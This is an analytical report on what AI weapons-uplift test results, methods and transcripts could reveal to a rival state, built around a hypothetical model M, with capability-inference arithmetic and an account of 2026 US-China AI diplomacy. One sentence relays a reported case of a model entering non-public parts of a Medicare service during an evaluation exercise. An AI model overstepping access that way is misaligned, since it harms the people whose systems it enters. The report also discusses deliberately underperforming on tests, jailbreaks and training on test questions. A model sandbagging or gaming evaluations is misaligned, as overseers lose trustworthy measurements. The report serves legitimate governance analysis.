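# What AI weapons-uplift test results reveal to rival states about frontier model capabilities

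## What weapons-uplift tests measure and who might exchange the results

A weapons-uplift test measures how much an AI model improves someone's ability to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out a serious cyberattack. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. A model gives little uplift by reciting textbook chemistry, which people can already find in a library, but it may give a lot by helping a beginner work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing.

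Developers run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, whether released or not. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) write that the tests help a developer decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, how tightly to guard it and what to report to outsiders. They expect testing by the developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors.

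If two rival states agreed not to let their AI systems help people build such weapons, each could also use test results as evidence that the other was keeping its word. But the model tested is a strategic asset, and the results may show a rival how capable it is, how its developer draws out that capability, and where the protections around it fail. An official deciding what to disclose therefore has to know what each part of a result reveals, which depends on how the tests work.

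### Four kinds of test

The cheapest kind of test is a question set, a fixed list of questions whose answers testers mark against a key. Some questions are multiple choice, while others describe a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and ask for the cause. Testers can run the same list on many models and compare them, which makes question sets useful for tracking progress over time. Shevlane and colleagues recommend a wide range of difficulty so that testers can see when a model is approaching a danger threshold. But a question set measures the model's knowledge, and testers have to infer uplift from that. A person might have found the right answer with a search engine anyway, or might get it from the model and still fail at the experiment.

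A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. The task is usually a harmless stand-in for one step of making a weapon. Both groups can use ordinary resources such as the internet, but only one can use the model.

An invented trial shows the arithmetic. Each group has 60 people. Without the model 24 of them succeed, or 40%. With the model 39 succeed, or 65%. The uplift is 25 percentage points. Chance affects both figures, since another 120 volunteers would have done a little better or worse, and the usual way to express this is a standard error:

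√(0.40 × 0.60 / 60 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 60) ≈ 0.088, or about 8.8 percentage points.

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 25 gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 42 points. So the trial is good evidence that the model helps, but it measures the size of the gain poorly. True gains of 10 and 40 points would both fit the data, and models with those gains might call for quite different treatment. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many volunteers, 480 in all, which is a lot of people to train and supervise for laboratory work.

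The 25-point figure also depends on who took part and what the comparison group could use. Trained biologists might gain less from the same model than beginners would, because more of them would succeed without it. The gain would probably also be smaller if the comparison group could use an older AI model. Without these details, a trial result is hard to interpret, for the state that ran the trial as much as for a rival.

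Expert red-teaming relies on judgement. Specialists in fields such as virology or chemical weapons spend days trying to get useful help from the model, then assess how far a malicious user would have got. They can follow leads that a fixed list of questions would not cover. In an early example mentioned by Shevlane and colleagues, red-teamers examined GPT-4's skill at cybersecurity operations and its ability to buy certain chemical compounds before OpenAI released it. Red-teaming results are the hardest to compare across countries, because two teams of experts may look at the same conversation and disagree about how dangerous it was.

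For cyberattacks, testers often let the model work alone as an agent, using software tools and choosing each step based on the last. They build a practice network with planted weaknesses, set a goal such as reading a file on a protected machine, and count how many of the necessary steps the agent completes. The test is relevant to uplift even though no human attacker takes part, because someone with few skills could start the same agent and let it run.

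AI agents sometimes act outside the exercise they are placed in. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that a model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients.

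### How testers get the model's best performance

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through prompting, tools, extra computing time or further training. At the low end, testers rewrite the prompt a few times. With more effort, they let the model attempt each task repeatedly and keep the best attempt, or they build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. They can go further still by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data or tasks, such as worked solutions to problems like those in the test.

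The gains can be large and can come late. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step significantly improved its performance. Even an honest tester would have underestimated GPT-3 in its first months.

Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little effort, so that its score falls below what it can do. This complicates arms control because a state can produce a reassuringly low score without lying, by putting little effort into the test.

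A model's test score can depend on its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving dangerous help. If they are active during a test, a refusal counts as a failure, so the score reflects both what the model can do and what its developer allows it to do. Testers who want to measure only the model's ability therefore switch off the filters or use a version without refusal training.

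Testing a model with its safeguards on is still worthwhile because it approximates what an ordinary user could obtain. But users may find a jailbreak, which is an input or method that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block, and someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing both with and without additions such as filters and tools. They also warn that a test at the very end of development may reveal little about the underlying model, especially if the developer has already fine-tuned it for safety.

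### A report on model M

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical example. Two rival states, State A and State B, have agreed to ban AI help with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. They have also agreed on a test with a maximum score of 100 and a limit of 80. State A has a frontier model, M, that it has not released, so State B cannot test it. State A must now report on M.

State A's testers remove M's safeguards. M scores 52 with ordinary prompting and 70 after serious elicitation work. State A reports the score of 70, which is 10 points under the limit. If the testers had stopped at ordinary prompting, State A could have truthfully reported a margin of 28 points.

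State A holds much more than the number 70. The result package is everything it could hand over after the test, and it has six layers.

| Layer | Contents | For model M |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether the model is above or below the limit | Below 80 |
| Score | The overall result | 70 of 100 |
| Scores by task | The result on each task or group of tasks | Where M gained its 70 points and where it lost the other 30 |
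| Method | The prompts, scaffold, fine-tuning, computing time and number of attempts, and how the testers removed the safeguards | The steps that raised M from 52 to 70 |
| Transcripts | The full record of what testers put in, what the model wrote and which tools it used | M's work on every task, including any dangerous answers |
| Test questions | The questions and tasks themselves, with the marking key | The content of the agreed test |

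A threshold report gives only a verdict, that a model is above or below an agreed limit, and leaves out the score. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for competing companies. A developer would tell the others when a model had passed certain danger thresholds, but would not share further detail until it deployed the model. The thresholds could be high enough to keep the reports coarse.

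The layers run roughly from least to most detail, but State A can share them in any order, and they overlap more than they appear to in the table. Transcripts contain the prompts and the questions, so sharing them reveals most of the test and a good part of the method. Together, the scores of 52 and 70 show that State A's elicitation adds 18 points on this test. That is information about State A's engineers as well as about M, so an official should count the 52 as part of the method.

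The two states could agree on a test's subjects, difficulty and marking rules, and leave the questions with a body that keeps them secret. Secrecy would make it harder for developers to train a model on the test material, which Shevlane and colleagues warn they might do by accident or in order to pass. They compare the deliberate version to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and advise auditors to keep some questions private.

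### Revealing a capability and passing on know-how

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what Americans and Chinese can safely discuss in "track II" meetings, which are unofficial contacts between private citizens of different countries. It distinguishes two ways a country can lose by sharing information with a rival. Proliferation is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capability. Unintended capabilities disclosure is the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about the level of such capability its country has.

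If State B learns that M scored 70, it learns M's level of capability, but its own models don't improve. If it also learns which scaffold and fine-tuning data raised M's score from 52 to 70, it may be able to do the same with its own model, which would be proliferation. One disclosure often conveys both kinds of information. For example, a description of a clever elicitation method provides know-how and also hints that State A has a model on which the method works.

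Guest and Williams use "unintended" in the definition to exclude information that a government chooses to release, for instance under an arms-control agreement. The 70 that State A decides to report is therefore a deliberate disclosure. Anything else State B infers from it, such as how capable M is at tasks unrelated to weapons, would be unintended. The practical question for State A is how far those inferences go beyond what it meant to disclose.

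People can draw such inferences even without a numerical result. Guest and Williams observe that if people learn a developer has begun red-teaming for a particular dangerous capability, they may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models could plausibly have it. A sudden tightening of the developer's precautions could have the same effect. By that reasoning, State A reveals something about M just by reporting that M was worth testing.

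Guest and Williams describe several ways in which disclosure could hurt the country that makes it. A rival that learns of another country's superior AI cyber defences might invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete outside cyber. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as fragile AI systems in critical infrastructure, knows where to attack. A rival that is less uncertain about what it faces may also take bolder hostile action, even if it learns that the other side is strong, because its uncertainty had been part of what deterred it.

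In discussing proliferation, Guest and Williams distinguish tests of offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon, from tests of evasive capabilities, which would help an AI system escape human oversight. They think methods for testing evasive capabilities are safer to share. Testers often have to make a model more likely to show the ability they are measuring, so a good method for measuring offensive skill is also partly a method for producing it. Weapons-uplift tests measure offensive capabilities. Guest and Williams add in a footnote that a country might prefer its rivals to struggle even to measure their own offensive capabilities, because a state that doesn't know what its model can do will find it harder to plan around that model. By that reasoning, a well-made test would be useful to State B regardless of M's score.

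Shevlane and colleagues sort the hazardous information by type, and their four kinds fit the result package fairly well.

- **Results.** Evidence that a new offensive technology works could prompt others to invest in weapons programmes or cyberattacks. The paper repeats a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. The verdict, the score and the scores by task are all results in this sense.
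- **Evaluation datasets.** Someone who obtains the test questions can fine-tune a model on them and so make it better at the very thing that the test was meant to detect.
- **Elicitation techniques.** Prompts and fine-tuning recipes that draw dangerous abilities out of one model may work on similar models. The paper urges most caution where finding the technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment. In the package this is the method.
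- **Trained models.** Testers may train a dangerous model in order to study it. The paper distinguishes routine fine-tuning by known methods from work original enough to count as research, and compares the latter to "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists deliberately give a virus new abilities.

This scheme has no separate heading for transcripts, which contain results, questions, technique and M's answers. An official should treat them as at least as sensitive as the most sensitive thing in them. The package does not include trained models, but State A must still consider them, because it needed a version of M without safeguards to run the test. If State A made that version specially, a copy may still be on a server after the report has gone to State B, and stealing that copy would help State B more than any document would.

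Both papers base their arguments on how tests work, and neither measures how much a rival has gained, or would gain, from a given disclosure. They are a good guide to the kinds of harm to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how large those harms would be, since that depends on the particular result and on what the rival already has.

### Where US–China diplomacy stands

Results could pass from a developer to its own government, between competing companies, between allies or between rivals. Exchange between rivals is the hardest, and the United States and China are the obvious example. Official contact between them on AI is recent and limited. They held talks on military applications in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent a team of technical experts while the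 Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Those delegations would have made little progress on a technical subject such as elicitation methods.

The United States and China then held no official AI talks for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The gap ended in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with President Xi Jinping to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that during the visit US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Many weapons-uplift tests have a similar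 purpose, since they measure what a terrorist group or a lone attacker could do with a model's help.

On September 20, after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the US had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him on the need to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes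 the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

An incident channel carries warnings after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't give either side regular evidence of what the other's models can do. As of mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would count as a reportable incident.

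A remark by Bessent on 10 November comes closest to describing an exchange of results. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Best practices are advice on how to test, so the countries would be discussing only the method part of the result package, not verdicts or scores. This might still be sensitive. Discussing how much access auditors should have would reveal little, but Guest and Williams would not want a rival to have technical detail on how to draw weapons knowledge out of a model. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the planned talks did not list pre-release testing.

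Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also insisted that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This suggests that Washington would be wary of a request for M's transcripts.

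None of these accounts reports an agreement to exchange the results of weapons-uplift tests, or a ban on AI weapons help that such an exchange could verify. The United States and China do not yet have an arrangement like the one between State A and State B. Their presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust between the governments could hinder even that.

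## Estimating what a score tells a rival about overall capability

State A has disclosed that model M scored 70 on the agreed test. State B probably cares more about how good M is at other tasks, such as writing software and planning military logistics. It can make a reasonable estimate from that score, because a model that does well on one demanding test usually does well on others.

### Why the scores rise together

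Answering a hard question about virology or network intrusion mostly requires ordinary abilities, such as following a long technical passage, recalling facts and reasoning over several steps. A developer that improves these abilities for its customers will usually raise its models' weapons-test scores too, even unintentionally.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the link between test scores and overall capability in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varied most between models. That combination gave each model a single capability number and accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

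Ren and colleagues next checked whether the same models ranked in the same order on various safety tests. One was WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The rank correlation with general capability was −87.5% for the biology questions, −86.0% for cyber and −81.1% for chemistry. The correlations are negative because every test was scored so that higher meant safer, and on WMDP a model is safer if it knows less. The more capable models therefore tended to know more about these weapons and cyberattacks.

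These figures are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues report that American students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of ordinary AI benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, though this comparison slightly favors WMDP, because WMDP was compared with a combination of 12 tests, which is a more stable measure than any one of them.

WMDP measures only knowledge, but there is similar evidence for tests in which a model works as an agent. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models and found that a small number of underlying abilities explained performance, and that simpler tests precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. A forecasting study in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* first predicts a general measure of capability,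 then uses it to predict agent scores, including scores on the cybersecurity test Cybench. The study checked its methods against past results from 38 models. A rival would do the reverse, inferring general capability from the score on a particular test. All three studies used automated tests, so the link is less certain for controlled trials with human volunteers.

A rival would most likely use the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. These estimates explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new models appear.

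### From a score of 70 to an estimate of M

The formula at the centre of the method gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general capability, and b is the test's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model gets half the questions right. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The figures below are invented, but their scale is similar to that of the public index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that index in September 2026.

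State B can estimate the slope a and the difficulty b by running the agreed test on its own models, whose general capability θ it already knows. For example, if its best model has a θ of 150 and scores 50, and an older one has a θ of 140 and scores 27, those results fit a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because State B only needs its own models' scores.

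**Turning the formula round.** State B puts in M's score and solves for θ:

θ = 150 + (1 / 0.1) × ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 158.5

The rival has to allow for error, because M might be unusually good or bad at weapons questions for a model of its general ability. Suppose this source of error has a standard deviation of 5 points on the capability scale. If the test has 100 questions, chance adds an error of about 2.2 points. The combined error is √(5² + 2.2²), or about 5.5 points.

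Before the report, State B assumed that M was about as good as State B's own best model, with a θ of 150 and a standard deviation of 10. The new evidence alone gives an estimate of 158.5, with a standard error of 5.5. In combining the two, State B should give the new evidence a weight of 10² / (10² + 5.5²), or about 0.77. Its estimate therefore moves 77% of the way from 150 to 158.5, to about 156.5, and the standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.77), or about 4.8.

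If the best models improve by 1.3 points a month (also invented), a gap of 6.5 points is a lead of five months. The 95% interval runs from State A trailing by about two months to leading by a year. State B therefore still can't estimate the size of the lead precisely, but it now puts the probability that M is ahead at about 91%, up from 50%.

A gap of this size is realistic for an unreleased model. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the strongest scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, 6.9 points above its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2. A rival judging only by the released models would have underestimated Anthropic's strongest model by about that much.

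### How much less a threshold report reveals

Suppose State A had reported only that M was below 80. On this test, a score of 80 corresponds to a θ of about 164. State B already thought there was an 89% chance that M would be below 80, so the report would hardly have changed its mind. The table compares this with the other possibilities.

| What State A reports | State B's estimate of θ | Standard deviation | Chance that M is ahead of State B's best model |
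|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 10 | 50% |
| "Below 80" | 148.1 | 8.7 | 44% |
| "70" | 156.5 | 4.8 | 91% |
| "Above 80" | 164.8 | 6.1 | Over 99% |

If State B had seen only the verdict, it would have become slightly more inclined to think it was ahead, but the score leads it to conclude the opposite.

Information theory gives a common unit for comparing the reports, the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Halving the standard deviation of an estimate also gives one bit. The score of 70 gives slightly more, because it cuts State B's standard deviation by slightly more than half. "Below 80" gives at most 0.17 bits, because State B expected it.

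The last row of the table shows that a threshold report can reveal nearly as much as an exact score when the result is surprising, as "above 80" would have been to State B. How much a report reveals also depends on where the limit is set. If the two states had set it at 50, in the middle of State B's expectations, either verdict would have cut the standard deviation to about 7. A state that wants its threshold reports to reveal little should therefore prefer a limit well above the score its rival expects, though that may not be the limit that best separates safe models from dangerous ones.

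State B would learn more from several reports than from one. If State A disclosed M's score on another test, in a different field and with independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation of State B's estimate would fall from 4.8 to about 3.6. Scores for successive models would also show how fast State A was improving. If State A instead reported only whether each model crossed a threshold, State B would not learn roughly where State A stood until the first model crossed it.

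Outsiders are quick to use a series of results from one developer's models. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published results for 13 of the company's models on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. Explaining the decision in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Two days later the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from these figures that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

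A short series of scores can mislead, though. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where the pace hadn't changed. Ho and colleagues had results from many models and benchmarks, while State B would have only a few scores from one test.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

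#### The correlation may be weaker among leading models

The example assumes a correlation of about 0.88 between the score and general capability, almost the same as Ren and colleagues found for biology. But their sample ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. Models that differ that much are easier to rank correctly than models of similar strength, like those State B is comparing with M.

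If the spread among the models in such a sample were twice State B's uncertainty about M, the same correlation would imply noise of about 11 points. A score of 70 would then move State B's estimate only to 153.8, with a standard deviation of 7.4, and the inferred lead would shrink from five months to three. The result depends more on this noise than on anything else in the calculation, and I know of no published figure for it among frontier models on weapons tests.

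#### Specialised strengths and weaknesses

Leading models have different strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Someone who saw only the software scores would have put Fable three points ahead, although it was two points behind overall. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

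Deviations of two to four points therefore seem ordinary, and the example's 5 points for a weapons test is not unreasonably large. State B could reduce the error by studying models that State A's developers have already released, since a company's models tend to keep the same strengths across generations.

#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, and small differences in score then correspond to large and very uncertain differences in capability. On the agreed test, going from 70 to 72 correct answers adds about one point to the implied θ, while going from 97 to 99 adds about 11. A couple of badly written questions could account for the whole change from 97 to 99.

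Saturation has already affected the public indices. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of how Anthropic applied the method to its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that most available benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its index score less certain. Even a widely tested model's score has a sizeable margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

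A saturated test helps State A by hiding the size of its lead. But it is a poor test for arms control because it can't distinguish a slightly dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one.

#### Narrow training

A developer can change a model's weapons score without changing its general capability much. Fine-tuning on laboratory protocols would raise the score, and leaving virology papers out of the training data would lower it, perhaps by a lot. The model with the lower score could still be excellent at mathematics and software.

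The developers of the models that Ren and colleagues studied in 2024 probably had little reason to train for or against WMDP. A ban would give developers a strong reason to remove weapons knowledge and keep everything else. If they succeeded, the correlation would weaken and State B's inference would become less reliable, which would help both State A's secrecy and the agreement's purpose. Removing this knowledge might work less well for cyberattacks than for biology, since the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it.

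#### Deliberate underperformance

State A could also lower the score on purpose, by testing half-heartedly or by training M to fail. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has made an argument about pretraining loss that applies here. As 机器之心 summarises it, a company can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because no customer pays for a good loss figure. To make a broad capability index look worse, the company would have to make its product worse or lie, and auditors could more easily catch a lie.

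Weapons tests are more like loss in this respect. No legitimate customer wants a model that is good at making nerve agents, so a state loses little by making M look bad at it. State B should therefore treat 70 as closer to a minimum than a neutral measurement. If M could have scored 85, the implied θ would be about 167 instead of 158.5.

Honest differences in elicitation have the same effect. M's score of 52 with ordinary prompting implies a θ of about 151, nearly eight points below the θ implied by the score of 70. That gap is about six months of progress at the assumed pace. So State B needs to know roughly how hard State A's testers tried to elicit M's capabilities, and whether State B tried equally hard with its own models when it worked out a and b.

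#### Turning points into months

The pace of 1.3 points a month is an assumption too, and the real pace changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Using the older trend would have made every lead look almost twice as long as it was.

More recent figures are higher still. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, uses a METR chart's trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. At that pace, State A's 6.5 points would be a lead of less than three months.

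The post also gives a small example of how people try to identify models from scores published without names. The METR chart showed unnamed Anthropic models by date. From the dates and scores, dprkay guessed that two were versions of base models Anthropic had already released and that another belonged to Mythos, then the company's largest family. An intelligence agency would make the same kind of guess with better information. If State A reports scores for several unnamed models, it should assume that State B will try to work out which is which.

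### Why the score doesn't show how State A got there

Even a perfect estimate of θ would leave State B unsure how State A's developers had reached it. Ho and colleagues describe capability with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + algorithmic quality

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model, and k is a constant. Algorithmic quality covers everything that lets a developer get more from the same compute. A given capability could come from a huge training run with ordinary methods or a modest one with excellent methods. These runs can differ greatly in size, since Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability has been falling about sixfold a year. They are very unsure of this figure, with estimates ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

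Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. A LessWrong user replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" means the largest models could have used more.

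Those estimates of compute were too high, even though the estimators could use the released models as much as they liked and look up their scores on dozens of benchmarks. State B has one score from M, a model it has never used, so it is much less able to estimate how much compute M took to train.

A rival would also struggle to tell which stage of training had raised a model's score. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost identical pretraining loss, according to 机器之心, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored much worse on the index, at 137 against 149. Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in different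 configurations, but this doesn't affect comparisons within one company.

State B can solve the equation for algorithmic quality if it has M's score and knows roughly how much compute State A used to train M, which it might learn from chip purchases or power use. A high score from a small training run would show that much better methods exist, and State B might put more effort into finding them. State A should therefore treat M's training compute as sensitive even when it is willing to disclose the score.

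AI companies already act as if a single technical figure can help rivals. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that they usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. In the article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that publishing even an approximate figure had a competitive downside.

Anthropic made a similar distinction when it let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely give their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

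### What State B can infer from the testing itself

The signals that Guest and Williams describe, new red-teaming and suddenly tighter precautions, can reach State B before any result does. How much State B should infer from them depends on how often State A would have taken the same steps anyway.

Suppose State B thinks there is a 20% chance that M can give serious help with a bioweapon. It believes that State A would order a special biological test 95% of the time if M had that ability, and 30% of the time if it didn't. When State B hears about the test, its estimate should rise to

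(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.44

News of the test has more than doubled the probability. If State A ran the same test on every new model, both percentages would be 100 and the estimate would stay at 20%. A rival therefore learns nothing from the fact that a routine test is taking place, but it does learn something from an unscheduled test or the sudden repeat of an earlier one.

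Precautions work in a similar way. Guest and Williams give the example of Anthropic's safety levels. The company promised that once its models reached a higher level of risk, it would tighten security around their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), limit who knows certain information and control internal use. Outsiders might not notice such changes, so mentioning them in a meeting could reveal something new. If the changes are already visible, discussing them reveals less.

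The topics officials raise can also be a clue. Guest and Williams warn that if one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first delegation's models have improved in biology. State A's negotiators could give away the subject of a worrying result just by asking for more biology questions in the agreed test.

Training delays are an unreliable guide to whether a company has a stronger unreleased model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). A rival might have guessed that the company had a much stronger model in-house, and four days later Anthropic's own figures showed that it did. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a better pretraining loss than anything it had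 released, and 机器之心 reports no similar delay there, so an analyst who relied on delays would have missed that model.

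## Finding what test methods and transcripts would teach a rival's developers

State B can estimate how capable M is from a score of 70, but it can't tell how State A's testers got M to perform that well. It would learn that from the method layer and the transcripts, so sharing them risks proliferation.

How much a rival's developers would gain from a disclosure depends on what they can already do. If they train large models, read the published research and have plenty of computing power, they could probably find most of State A's methods themselves eventually, so a disclosure would mainly save them time.

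### What each part of the method is worth

Prompts are the easiest part to copy. A general instruction, such as asking for a plan before an answer, works on many models, but wording that corrects a quirk of M may not help another. State B's team can try hundreds of prompts in a few days, so seeing State A's prompts would save it little time unless one of them was surprising.

The number of attempts takes no skill to copy. If a model solves a task on a fraction p of its tries, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

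1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. State B could rerun its own tests with more attempts, but knowing how many attempts State A allowed would help it interpret M's score of 70. Suppose M had ten attempts at each task and the testers counted the best one. If all the tasks were equally hard, M would solve only about 11 of 100 on a single try. Real tasks vary a lot in difficulty, so the single-try score would be much higher than 11, though still below 70. State B would overrate M if it compared the 70 with scores its own models got on one try per task.

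The computing budget similarly shows roughly how long extra computing time kept improving M's results, which could save State B some wasted spending. But the gains stop at different points for different models.

Tools such as a web browser or a command line work with any model that has learned to use them. The list of tools is rarely secret, since most are obvious.

A scaffold is worth more. The general ideas are public, such as having the model keep notes or hand parts of a job to copies of itself. The valuable details are those engineers find by watching runs fail, such as when to restart a stuck attempt. State B could put its own model inside State A's scaffold with fairly small changes.

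Fine-tuning data can take scarce experts a long time to write. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work behind one biology test at OpenAI. Experts with PhDs wrote out more than 100 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, and reviewers kept 52, with three questions each. Twelve other PhD biologists then answered a sample so the team could compare models with people. Training data of the same quality would need similar labor, and because it is only text, State B could train any of its models on it.

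When testers use reinforcement learning, the reward is the rule that decides which attempts count as successes. A careless rule trains the model to look successful without succeeding. State A may have wasted several training runs before finding a rule that worked, and State B could skip those runs by copying it. If the test has a marking key, the key can serve as the reward.

So the scaffold, the fine-tuning data and the reward design deserve the most protection. A list of State A's failed attempts also deserves some, because it would save State B from repeating them.

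Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls such techniques and data "capability keys", meaning information that unlocks abilities in a model without much more computing power. He warns that publishing them can't be undone and points out that they work on old models as well as new ones. If State B obtained State A's scaffold, it could improve every model it had kept, including models that had already passed the agreed test.

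### What the gap between 52 and 70 gives away

State A might withhold the whole method and publish only the two scores, perhaps to prove that its testers had made an effort. State B would still see the 18-point gap.

The figure is imprecise. If the test has 100 questions and the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 5 to 31 points. It would probably be narrower because both runs used the same questions. Still, State B could be confident that the elicitation had helped.

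State B would then compare the gain with its own. Suppose its best model scores 44 with ordinary prompting and 50 after its testers have done their best. The formula from the previous section converts all four scores to the capability scale.

| | Ordinary prompting | Best elicitation | Gain from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's model M | 150.8 | 158.5 | 7.7 |
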